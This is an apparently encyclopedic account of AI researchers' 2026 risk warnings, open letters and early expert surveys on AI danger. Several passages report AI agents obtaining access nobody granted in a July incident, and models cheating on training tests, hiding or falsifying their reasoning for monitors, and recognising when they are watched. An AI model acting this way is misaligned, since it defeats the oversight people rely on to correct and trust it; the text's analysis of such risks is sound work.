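The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano two months later, on 16 November, in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano now said that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He may have changed his mind very little, since his earlier figure of 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms. He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. The episode's title, which describes AIs able to overthrow the government as possibly 12 months away, refers to that larger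 figure and concerns what AI would be able to do, not whether it would do it.

### Amodei's essay

According to paddo, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On Saturday 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the July incident had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned, could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet by turning other people's computers into a network it controlled, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

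Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
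- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He insisted that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He also thought the pause that others had demanded in 2023 had made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he argued, researchers could make good use of an extra year or two, because current models showed both how to build AI well and what could go wrong.

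The Council on Foreign Relations reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours. Its expert Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, compared the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. The Trump administration had already applied the same reasoning to countries. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

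Dave Karpf, who studies political communication and is not an AI researcher, accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that commercial competition made the risks worse. But he asked why the industry should police itself, especially on the advice of the company that was ahead. His objection is strongest against the agreements between companies and weaker against the outside evaluators, since Amodei wanted governments to make other companies admit them too.

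### Nanda, Irving and the video testimonies

On 29 September Reuters reported on videos collected by the AI safety non-profit Palisade Research, in which current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke directly to the public. The Jerusalem Post carried the story as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Participants said their fears were sincere, not marketing, and that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution.

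Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind and was now chief scientist of a non-profit organisation, answered the chief executives in an interview with Reuters. He said their version of pacing was "don't speed up a lot". He thought they exaggerated how much of the problem was coordination, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down. This is a reasonable reply to the prisoner's dilemma if a company's own conduct creates much of the danger, but a weaker one if a less careful rival would soon build the same system anyway, as the executives said they feared.

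### Staff doubts about releasing models

By November the argument inside the companies had shifted to unreleased models. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers had found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

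Mills described two technical problems. First, companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on the tests, sometimes by getting around safety rules. Second, researchers had relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that models write out before they answer, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

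Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

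Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story but few compared with the thousands of people the two companies employ. Because the sources were anonymous, readers could not tell how many were researchers, or even how many worked at the companies. The headline on the page called the models "too powerful to ever release", although some of the sources expected a solution.

### AI as a normal technology

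Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had published a detailed case against this way of seeing AI in April 2025. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but gradually and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished inventing an AI method from building products with it, which is slower, and from getting organisations to change how they operate, which is slower still. Electric power took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Where mistakes are dangerous, caution adds delay, often for good reason. One program for predicting sepsis in American hospitals looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers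 checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected AI to take decades to transform the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a system's danger comes from how much power it has, and that people can limit that power without matching the system's intelligence, by restricting its access, monitoring it, auditing it and building in automatic shut-offs, as engineers already do with other complex machines. In their view, a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would probably have failed at simpler jobs first, and nobody would then put it in charge of anything important. They considered catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discussed, and they took accidents, misuse, inequality and the concentration of power more seriously.

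Their point about slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals, but it does not address Christiano's concern, because an AI company can use a new model for AI research as soon as it has trained it, without waiting for customers to reorganise. The July incident is also a problem for the argument about control, because the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. Still, people noticed, investigated and tightened their safeguards before anyone was hurt, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a society to deal with a faulty technology. The main dispute is whether that would work with a much more capable system.

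In 2024 they had also argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk, because forecasters have no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. Hinton and Christiano conceded much of this when describing their own estimates. But a lack of evidence gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 0.1% to one of 10%, or the reverse.

LeCun remained the best-known AI scientist on the sceptical side. Scribner quoted his remark about a nuclear holocaust the day after Coxon's resignation, but LeCun had posted it in April, so it was not a reply to the resignation. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher's response to the chief executives' proposals, took up some common sceptical points. The researcher agreed that language models need far more data than people do and learn only superficially once training ends, and wrote that "the critics do have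 a point here". But the researcher no longer thought these weaknesses limited the danger much, because models could become steadily better at steering the world without overcoming them.

### What they feared, how soon, and what they wanted done

News stories in September often presented the warnings as one message. The speakers had in fact made different predictions.

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | What might happen | Chance | By when |
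|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | 8 September | AI kills everyone | None given | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | 9 September | AI kills everyone | Over 10% | Within ten years |
| Christiano | 9 September | People permanently lose control | 4%; 15% | One year; three years |
| Amodei | 12 September | A swarm of agents takes over the internet | None given | 6 to 12 months |
| Nanda | 29 September | Human extinction | At least 10% | None reported |

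Christiano estimated a 4% chance of a loss of control in a single year, after which he thought most people "could die". Hubinger estimated a 10% chance that everyone would die within ten years, which is about 1% a year if the risk is constant. Christiano's yearly figure is much higher, but the two estimates are for different outcomes. Amodei's swarm is the nearest of these dangers and the easiest to check, and the world could recover from it.

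In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree that the risk depends on these choices, but they would disagree about which ones matter, because they wanted governments to strengthen defences where people use AI, such as computer security, and to avoid policies that leave the technology in a few hands.

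Those who accepted the danger also disagreed about the remedy. Amodei wanted slower progress, with outsiders checking it. In September, Christiano had asked companies to slow down "as necessary" and to share evidence about risks. By November, he wanted them to pause progress in algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a superintelligence while the companies were still building it, and the companies would no longer be able to slow down even if they saw it going wrong.

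The *Personal Statement on AI Risk* challenged the assumption behind pacing that researchers will learn something useful in the extra time. It argued that models are getting so good at recognising when people are watching that future experiments will reveal almost nothing about how the models would behave if they were free. If that is right, Amodei's evaluators could spend a year inside a company and come away falsely reassured. Amodei's best answer is that current models still misbehave where researchers can see it, which is a reason to study them soon.

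Some insiders favoured keeping the most capable models inside the companies and selling outsiders only limited products based on them. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against concentrating AI in this way, because a few companies would hold the power and a failure at one of them could do more damage. Keeping the models inside would not address Christiano's concern either, since the intelligence explosion he feared would begin inside a company.

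## Open letters and joint statements

Researchers who sign an open letter, unlike those who give interviews, accept wording that someone else wrote and that they usually can't change. The nine texts below, all signed by AI researchers, cover different dangers and contain very different requests.

| Date | Text | Danger | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities | Unspecified "pitfalls" | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
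| July 2015 | Autonomous weapons | An arms race in weapons that pick their own targets | A ban on offensive ones |
| January 2017 | Asilomar principles | Several, including arms races and self-improving AI | Caution, cooperation and human control |
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Propaganda, job loss, loss of control | Six months without training anything stronger than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Human extinction | "Global priority" for the problem, with no particular measure |
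| March 2024 | Beijing statement | Catastrophe from AI that escapes control or helps build weapons | Red lines for all AI systems |
| June 2024 | Right to warn | A range, from inequality to extinction | Protection for staff who speak out |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A range, from lost jobs and freedoms to extinction | A prohibition, with conditions for lifting it |
| July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | AI progress too fast to understand or control | Tools for slowing down, in case people need them |

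The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised or hosted five of them: both 2015 letters, the Asilomar principles, the pause letter and the superintelligence statement.

### Research priorities, weapons and the Asilomar principles

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter, said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It called for research on how to gain AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls, but did not name any pitfalls. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, reported that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. By the time AI Magazine printed the letter, nearly 7,000 people had signed, including artists, futurists and filmmakers.

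Early signers included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that a superintelligent machine could kill everyone, and Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who spent the next few years telling the public not to worry about that. LeCun's and Etzioni's signatures are not evidence that they were afraid, because a person can consistently want AI to do what people want without expecting it to kill anyone. The best-known dissent came a few weeks later, when Andrew Ng compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

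Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) on 28 July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires. The letter defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. An armed quadcopter that hunts for people matching a description would count, but a cruise missile or a remotely piloted drone would not. The signers argued that such weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials. If one major power developed them, the signers expected others to mass-produce them until they became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", and terrorists and dictators would eventually buy them. The signers also worried that AI weapons would turn the public against AI in general.

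FLI counted researchers separately from other signatories, which most organisers of open letters don't do. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others had signed at the launch. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) passed on a later count of 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. Researchers were about 15% of that total, so quoting all 20,171 signatories as worried scientists would exaggerate the number almost sevenfold.

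Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, opposed the ban. Arkin (2015) noted that human soldiers regularly kill civilians. He argued that a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target because it doesn't need to protect itself. It also feels no anger and could report war crimes by the soldiers beside it. He called an outright ban premature and wanted a moratorium until researchers knew whether robots could save civilian lives.

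Arkin was thinking of a careful army using robots on narrow missions, while the signers were thinking of everyone else who would get them. A dictator could buy the same robots and use them without the same restraint. But a dictator might also ignore a ban, and then only the careful armies would give up the robots.

In 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. They asked only their own employers to refuse, whereas the 2015 signers had wanted a ban that would bind every country.

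In January 2017 FLI brought researchers and others to Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. They agreed on 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of the participants supported, so the final list doesn't show what they argued about. One principle was that self-improving AI should be under strict safety and control measures. Another was that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since there was no consensus. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed the principles.

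Six years later, FLI quoted one of the principles in its pause letter and called the list "widely-endorsed". According to that principle, advanced AI could bring a profound change in the history of life and people should manage it with "commensurate care and resources". FLI argued that this was not happening, so the companies should pause. But the principles had not mentioned a pause, so endorsing them in 2017 did not mean agreeing to one.

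### The pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate all the jobs, or "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. The letter calls on every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies do not. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and other AI research could continue.

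Yoshua Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter calling for a pause on AI development, but Geoffrey Hinton did not. Some of the names listed were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relays a report that the list had included Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, though neither had signed. FLI then began verifying signatures, which may be why its website shows 31,810 names, although Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 within two months.

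FLI had cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper as evidence that AI poses profound risks to society. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper, were furious. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper," Gebru wrote, as the Mail & Guardian reported. On 31 March, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a joint reply from the paper's four listed authors. The statement blamed the harms of AI on the people and companies that deploy it. As PC Gamer reported, it listed the harms as the exploitation of workers, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. It agreed with some of FLI's proposals but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. It also denied that the race to build larger models was "a preordained path where our only choice is how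 fast to run".

The criticism was partly unfair, since FLI's letter did mention propaganda, jobs and the power of "unelected tech leaders". But its one urgent demand, a six-month pause, concerned models that did not exist yet and would have left every product already on sale in place. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. A company could have argued that its next model was merely different, and the letter set no measure, such as computing power or a test score, for settling the question.

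While Gebru thought FLI had exaggerated what AI could do, other critics objected to its pessimism. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter in Ng's newsletter, called the pause "ill-advised" and complained that doomsayers had done a much better job than optimists of framing the story of AI.

### One sentence on extinction, and a reply

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a statement of only 22 words. The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the short text was meant to overcome this. (The preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.)

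The 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI names a danger but does not specify who causes it, how likely it is, when it might come or what anyone should do. Chief executives could therefore sign it and go on building AI, as Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signers at the release. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and several professors at Chinese universities among them, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. The organisers confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact.

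The press release made a stronger claim than the statement it announced. Its headline described the risk of extinction from AI as "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signers had agreed only that both risks deserved priority, not that they were equally likely. Someone who thought AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone could agree with the statement but not the headline.

In July, BCS, the British professional body for computing, published a reply, *open letter calls for AI to be recognised as force for good* (2023). Over 1,300 people agreed that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it would be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". They wanted Britain to lead in setting professional standards, with a code of conduct and well-funded regulation. Rashik Parmar, the BCS chief executive, said in the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts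 call AI a force for good* that the letter showed British technologists did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords".

The BCS letter had more signers than the extinction statement, but that doesn't mean more AI scientists agreed with it. BCS has tens of thousands of members across computing, and it described the signers as "technologists and thinkers", so many may never have worked on AI. Hinton could have accepted everything in the letter except its first clause, a flat denial for which the letter gives no argument. The extinction statement also gives no argument for its warning.

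The BBC also reported that the pause letter suggested superintelligent AI posed an "existential risk". This is a fair guess at what some of the signers meant, since they had asked about machines replacing people, but the phrase appears only in the titles of works in the letter's notes.

### Red lines, a right to warn and a prohibition

Chinese and Western scientists issued a joint statement after a small meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The signers included Hinton, Bengio and Russell and, from China, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu. They recalled that scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, and they proposed red lines for AI. No system should seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, deceive its makers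 about its abilities, or copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

The organisers invited the participants, so the statement is weak evidence of what Chinese AI scientists in general thought. It does show that some of the most senior scientists shared the fear of losing control of AI, a fact American officials often overlook when they say that China would never slow down. But neither group could commit its government to anything.

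Three months later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI, which had just dropped its rule against departing staff criticizing the company. They warned of dangers ranging from deeper inequality to extinction. They asked companies to stop banning criticism related to risk, let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, support open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only current employee to sign by name, said he had nothing to warn about at the time and signed to support the principle.

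The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not. The institute's website now shows 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as for the pause letter, but gives no separate figure for AI researchers.

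Unlike a six-month pause, this prohibition could last forever. The signers did not explain how to measure consensus or public support, or how close to superintelligence a company could get before breaking the rule. On X, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently left the Trump White House, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy.

### Pacing the Frontier

In mid-July 2026, more than 200 economists and prominent AI figures jointly urged action on the social and economic disruption from AI, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. On 28 July, employees of the frontier AI companies published another joint appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI had just disclosed the July break-in by its agents, and Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI's acceleration.

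The employees reasoned in three steps:

- AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and there is "a real risk" that AI will then advance faster than people can understand or control it.
- Industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with the risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.
- Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist.

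They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down, or specify the tools, who would decide when to use them, or what their own employers should do in the meantime. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". She explained that the companies wanted a neutral, government-backed way to check that a slowdown was happening and that every competitor was following the same rules. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, told her, "they don't want a pause".

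Some news organisations misreported the letter. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story on a local station's website, said that staff had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Someone who wanted development to continue at full speed for now, with the option of slowing it later, could have signed the statement but would have disagreed with the request the story described.

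akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, an independent copy of the list from launch day, records 1,134 signers, of whom 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Anthropic supplied 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Almost half therefore came from one company, and far from the largest. The list also includes a recruiter, a content producer and a public-sector salesman. Many signers gave no job title, so nobody can work out from it how many were AI researchers. By mid-September the total was 1,386.

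The researchers who did sign were unusually senior. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and later Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Other signatories included Ball, who was by then at OpenAI; Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks after signing; and Amodei, whose September essay called for an actual slowdown.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi attributed this breadth to the letter's wording. The letter separates preparing to intervene from intervening, uses the word "pacing" instead of "pause", and does not spell out the existential threats. He approved of the wording, though he would have been more explicit.

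Signers could add personal comments, and these differ much more than readers might expect from people who signed the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that people must slow it down to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish that coordination might be necessary, and wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for it without waiting for the government. Sutskever warned that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

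*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. Their endorsement made signing safer than it had been for OpenAI's staff in 2024, but almost a quarter of the launch-day signers still withheld their names. Some may have feared their employers, and others may have disliked publicity.

### Why people sign, and who doesn't

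The pause letter is the only one of these texts for which researchers have interviewed more than a few signers. The interviews show that people signed it with different views, which a count of signatures cannot show. One signer, James Koppel, told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high. Another, the technology executive Alessandro Perilli, wanted regulators to be able to examine the data and methods behind new models, but did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed anyway. Others hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down.

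A missing name is even harder to interpret. Most people who don't sign never explain why, and some may agree with the warning but dislike the organisers or fear for their jobs. Occasionally a non-signer does explain. In July 2026, as Willison (2026) noted, Anthropic did not sign an open letter in favour of AI models that anyone can download, and three days later it published its own position, saying it had never advocated banning them.

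If 1,000 of a field's 20,000 researchers sign a warning, the share of the field that agrees with it could be anywhere from 5%, if all the others reject it, to 100%, if all the others would have signed had someone asked them. Another thousand signatures would raise the minimum to 10% but leave the maximum unchanged.

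## Surveys of AI researchers before 2016

A survey, unlike an open letter, can estimate what share of a profession holds a view. The earliest known survey to cover AI researchers' views on the danger of their work was conducted in 1972, and about half of the respondents thought the danger was more than negligible. Few surveys followed over the next forty years. Their organisers questioned very different groups, usually about when machines would match human intelligence and only occasionally about what might happen then.

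### Michie's poll

Donald Michie tried out his questionnaire on the group at Villa Serbelloni in June 1972. The following February, his *Nature* article *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a wider poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He did not explain how he chose them or how many others he asked, so the response rate is unknown. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. He probably did, since Powell found the same questions in the papers from Villa Serbelloni.

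One question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". The researchers' published essays gave little sign that so many of them took the possibility seriously.

The choices were too coarse to show how worried people were. Two researchers who both put the chance of a takeover at 3% could have answered differently, one calling it negligible and the other substantial. Michie did not give a time frame or define a takeover, which could have meant a violent seizure of power or people gradually leaving decisions to machines. He also did not report how many people skipped the question.

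Most respondents expected success in machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. This is compatible with the answers about a takeover, because someone can expect a good outcome and still see a substantial risk of a terrible one.

Michie published the answers about timing only as a graph. According to AI Impacts, respondents split roughly evenly between expecting a computer with the intelligence of an adult human in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counted 63 respondents and found a median of 50 years. Respondents seem to have had only five choices, so those who expected such a machine in 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

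These forecasts were cautious for their time. Hardly anyone in the poll seems to have shared the forecast of three to eight years that Life magazine had attributed to Marvin Minsky. Grace compared the poll with a collection of public AI forecasts, which tend to be more optimistic than poll answers. The collection contained only eleven other forecasts from before 1980. Early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism may come partly from the few who volunteered a date in public.

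### Firschein and colleagues on AI products

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) used the Delphi method to question experts in three rounds about hypothetical products. They asked when each product would reach the prototype stage and the market, and how likely and desirable its effects were. They considered machines "still remote" from human thought, and chose products that a company might sell sooner than the machines Michie had asked about, which might be fifty years away.

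In the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum (1974), the four researchers described a list of 21 products and a panel of 41 AI experts. They expected prototypes of systems that could recognise people by face, voice or fingerprint in the late 1970s. Factory robots with sight and automatic medical diagnosis would follow by about 1980, and a typewriter that took dictation by the mid-1980s. They raised a concern about almost every product. Governments might use the recognition systems to monitor individuals, the robots might displace production workers, and the typewriter might displace secretaries. Better diagnosis might add to population pressure by lengthening lives.

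The study also raised more general concerns that decisions might end up in fewer hands, that people might depend completely on machines for economic forecasts, and that they might have less contact with one another if machines provided companionship and care. Some mobile laboratory robots were already fast and strong enough to injure someone, and the researchers thought them especially dangerous around children. They proposed a review board, like those in medicine, to recommend laws and safety guidelines.

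A magazine article carried the subheading "automatic thinkers may 'control' our future", but the closest concern in the text was people's dependence on machines. Some of the 41 experts may still have feared a takeover. The organisers had asked them about typewriters and factory robots, and their answers would not necessarily reveal fears about later machines. The article did not report how many experts held each worry.

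Firschein and his colleagues acknowledged their method's weaknesses. Answering all the rounds took about five hours, and some experts who disagreed with the approach replied half-heartedly. Participants also rated their own expertise, but experts tended to be modest and novices tended to overstate their knowledge. The ratings therefore bunched around "moderately expert", and the people who knew most had too little influence on the result. The organisers also consulted critics of AI, one of whom compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of reaching the moon.

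### Three decades with no known survey on risk

The 1973 conference where Firschein and his colleagues presented their study held three sessions on AI's funding, applications and impact. That interest did not lead to regular surveys. Grace knew of no other survey about human-level AI in the three decades after Michie's, and the next known survey to ask AI researchers about the danger of such machines took place in 2009.

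No known survey shows what share of researchers feared losing control of AI during the expert-systems boom of the 1980s, or in 1993, when Vernor Vinge predicted the end of the human era. No known survey from 2000 shows how many agreed with Bill Joy that some research was too dangerous to pursue. Somebody may have run a small poll that has since disappeared. The original record of a poll from as recently as 2006 is inaccessible.

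### Two conference polls, in 2006 and 2009

The 2006 poll took place at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in July to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the field's founding workshop. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* describes the poll as seemingly informal, with seven questions. One was when computers could "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", a phrase that echoes the founders' proposal. Of those who answered, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never", which leaves 18% for anything sooner.

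Many of the respondents were probably students, and nobody knows how many people took part, so the answers may not show that the profession was remarkably pessimistic. Some respondents may also have thought that "every aspect" included consciousness, which would make "never" a more natural answer.

The surviving descriptions of the poll do not mention a question about the dangers of AI, but speakers at the conference did discuss them. Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 workshop, thought that really smart machines were not far off and that the danger was political, because computing gave individuals and governments so much power. Trenchard More, who had also attended the workshop, hoped that machines would always be under human domination.

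In March 2009, a few weeks after the AAAI panel met at Asilomar, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. Most expected human-level AI within decades. Baum and his colleagues also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first such machine came from an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit, and the respondents disagreed widely. This question was better than Michie's in one respect, because it allowed for the possibility that the danger depends on who builds the machine.

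People who thought general AI was impossible or centuries away had little reason to attend a conference about building it, so the contrast with the AAAI panel's scepticism does not show that the profession was evenly divided.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

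To ask about danger, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that such machines would one day exist. Respondents divided 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, which was defined as an existential catastrophe. On average they gave 13% to a bad outcome and 18% to an extremely bad one, for a total of 31%.

The 31% is the average probability that respondents gave to a bad outcome, though people often misread it as a third of experts expecting disaster. The average would be the same if every respondent had answered 31%, or if 31% of them had been certain of a bad outcome and the rest had ruled it out. Respondents gave good or extremely good outcomes an average probability of 52%, so they were typically more hopeful than the usual description suggests.

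The average also depends on which groups Müller and Bostrom invited.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 17% | 18% |
| Two conferences on general AI and its impacts | 111 | 72 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 250 | 26 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 13% | 8% |

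The people at the first two kinds of conference supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and many of those at the first were philosophers. The members of the Greek association and the most-cited researchers were more clearly AI researchers by profession. Combining just these two groups gives

(26 × 19% + 29 × 21%) ÷ 55 = 20%

for a bad or extremely bad outcome, well below the 31% for the whole survey. This figure is shaky too, because it comes from only 55 people and nine in ten of the Greek association's members did not reply. But it is closer to an answer about what AI researchers thought. A one-in-five chance of a bad outcome is still a high estimate for people to give about their own work.

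One anonymous respondent feared a bad outcome that didn't involve a machine takeover. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, a collection of respondents' remarks, this person described a society in which a few super-rich people owned the technology and the majority had to "make do with very little". The respondent thought the lack of meaningful work might cause problems even if people shared the benefits more equally. Nils Nilsson had raised much the same concerns in 1984.

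### Why the results do not form a trend

| Date | Survey | Who answered | Replies | Question about danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | British and American computer scientists in or near AI | 67 | Risk of a machine takeover |
| By 1973 | Firschein and colleagues | AI experts | 41 | Effects of particular products |
| 2006 | AI@50 | Conference participants, probably including many students | Unknown | None known |
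| 2009 | Baum and colleagues | Participants at a conference on general AI | 21 | Chance of a bad outcome, depending on who builds the machine |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | People at conferences on AI theory and general AI, Greek AI researchers, most-cited AI researchers | 170 | Chances of five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad |

About half of those who answered Michie's survey saw more than a negligible risk. Müller and Bostrom's figure of 31% was an average probability, not a share of respondents, so the lower number doesn't show that researchers had become less worried over forty years.

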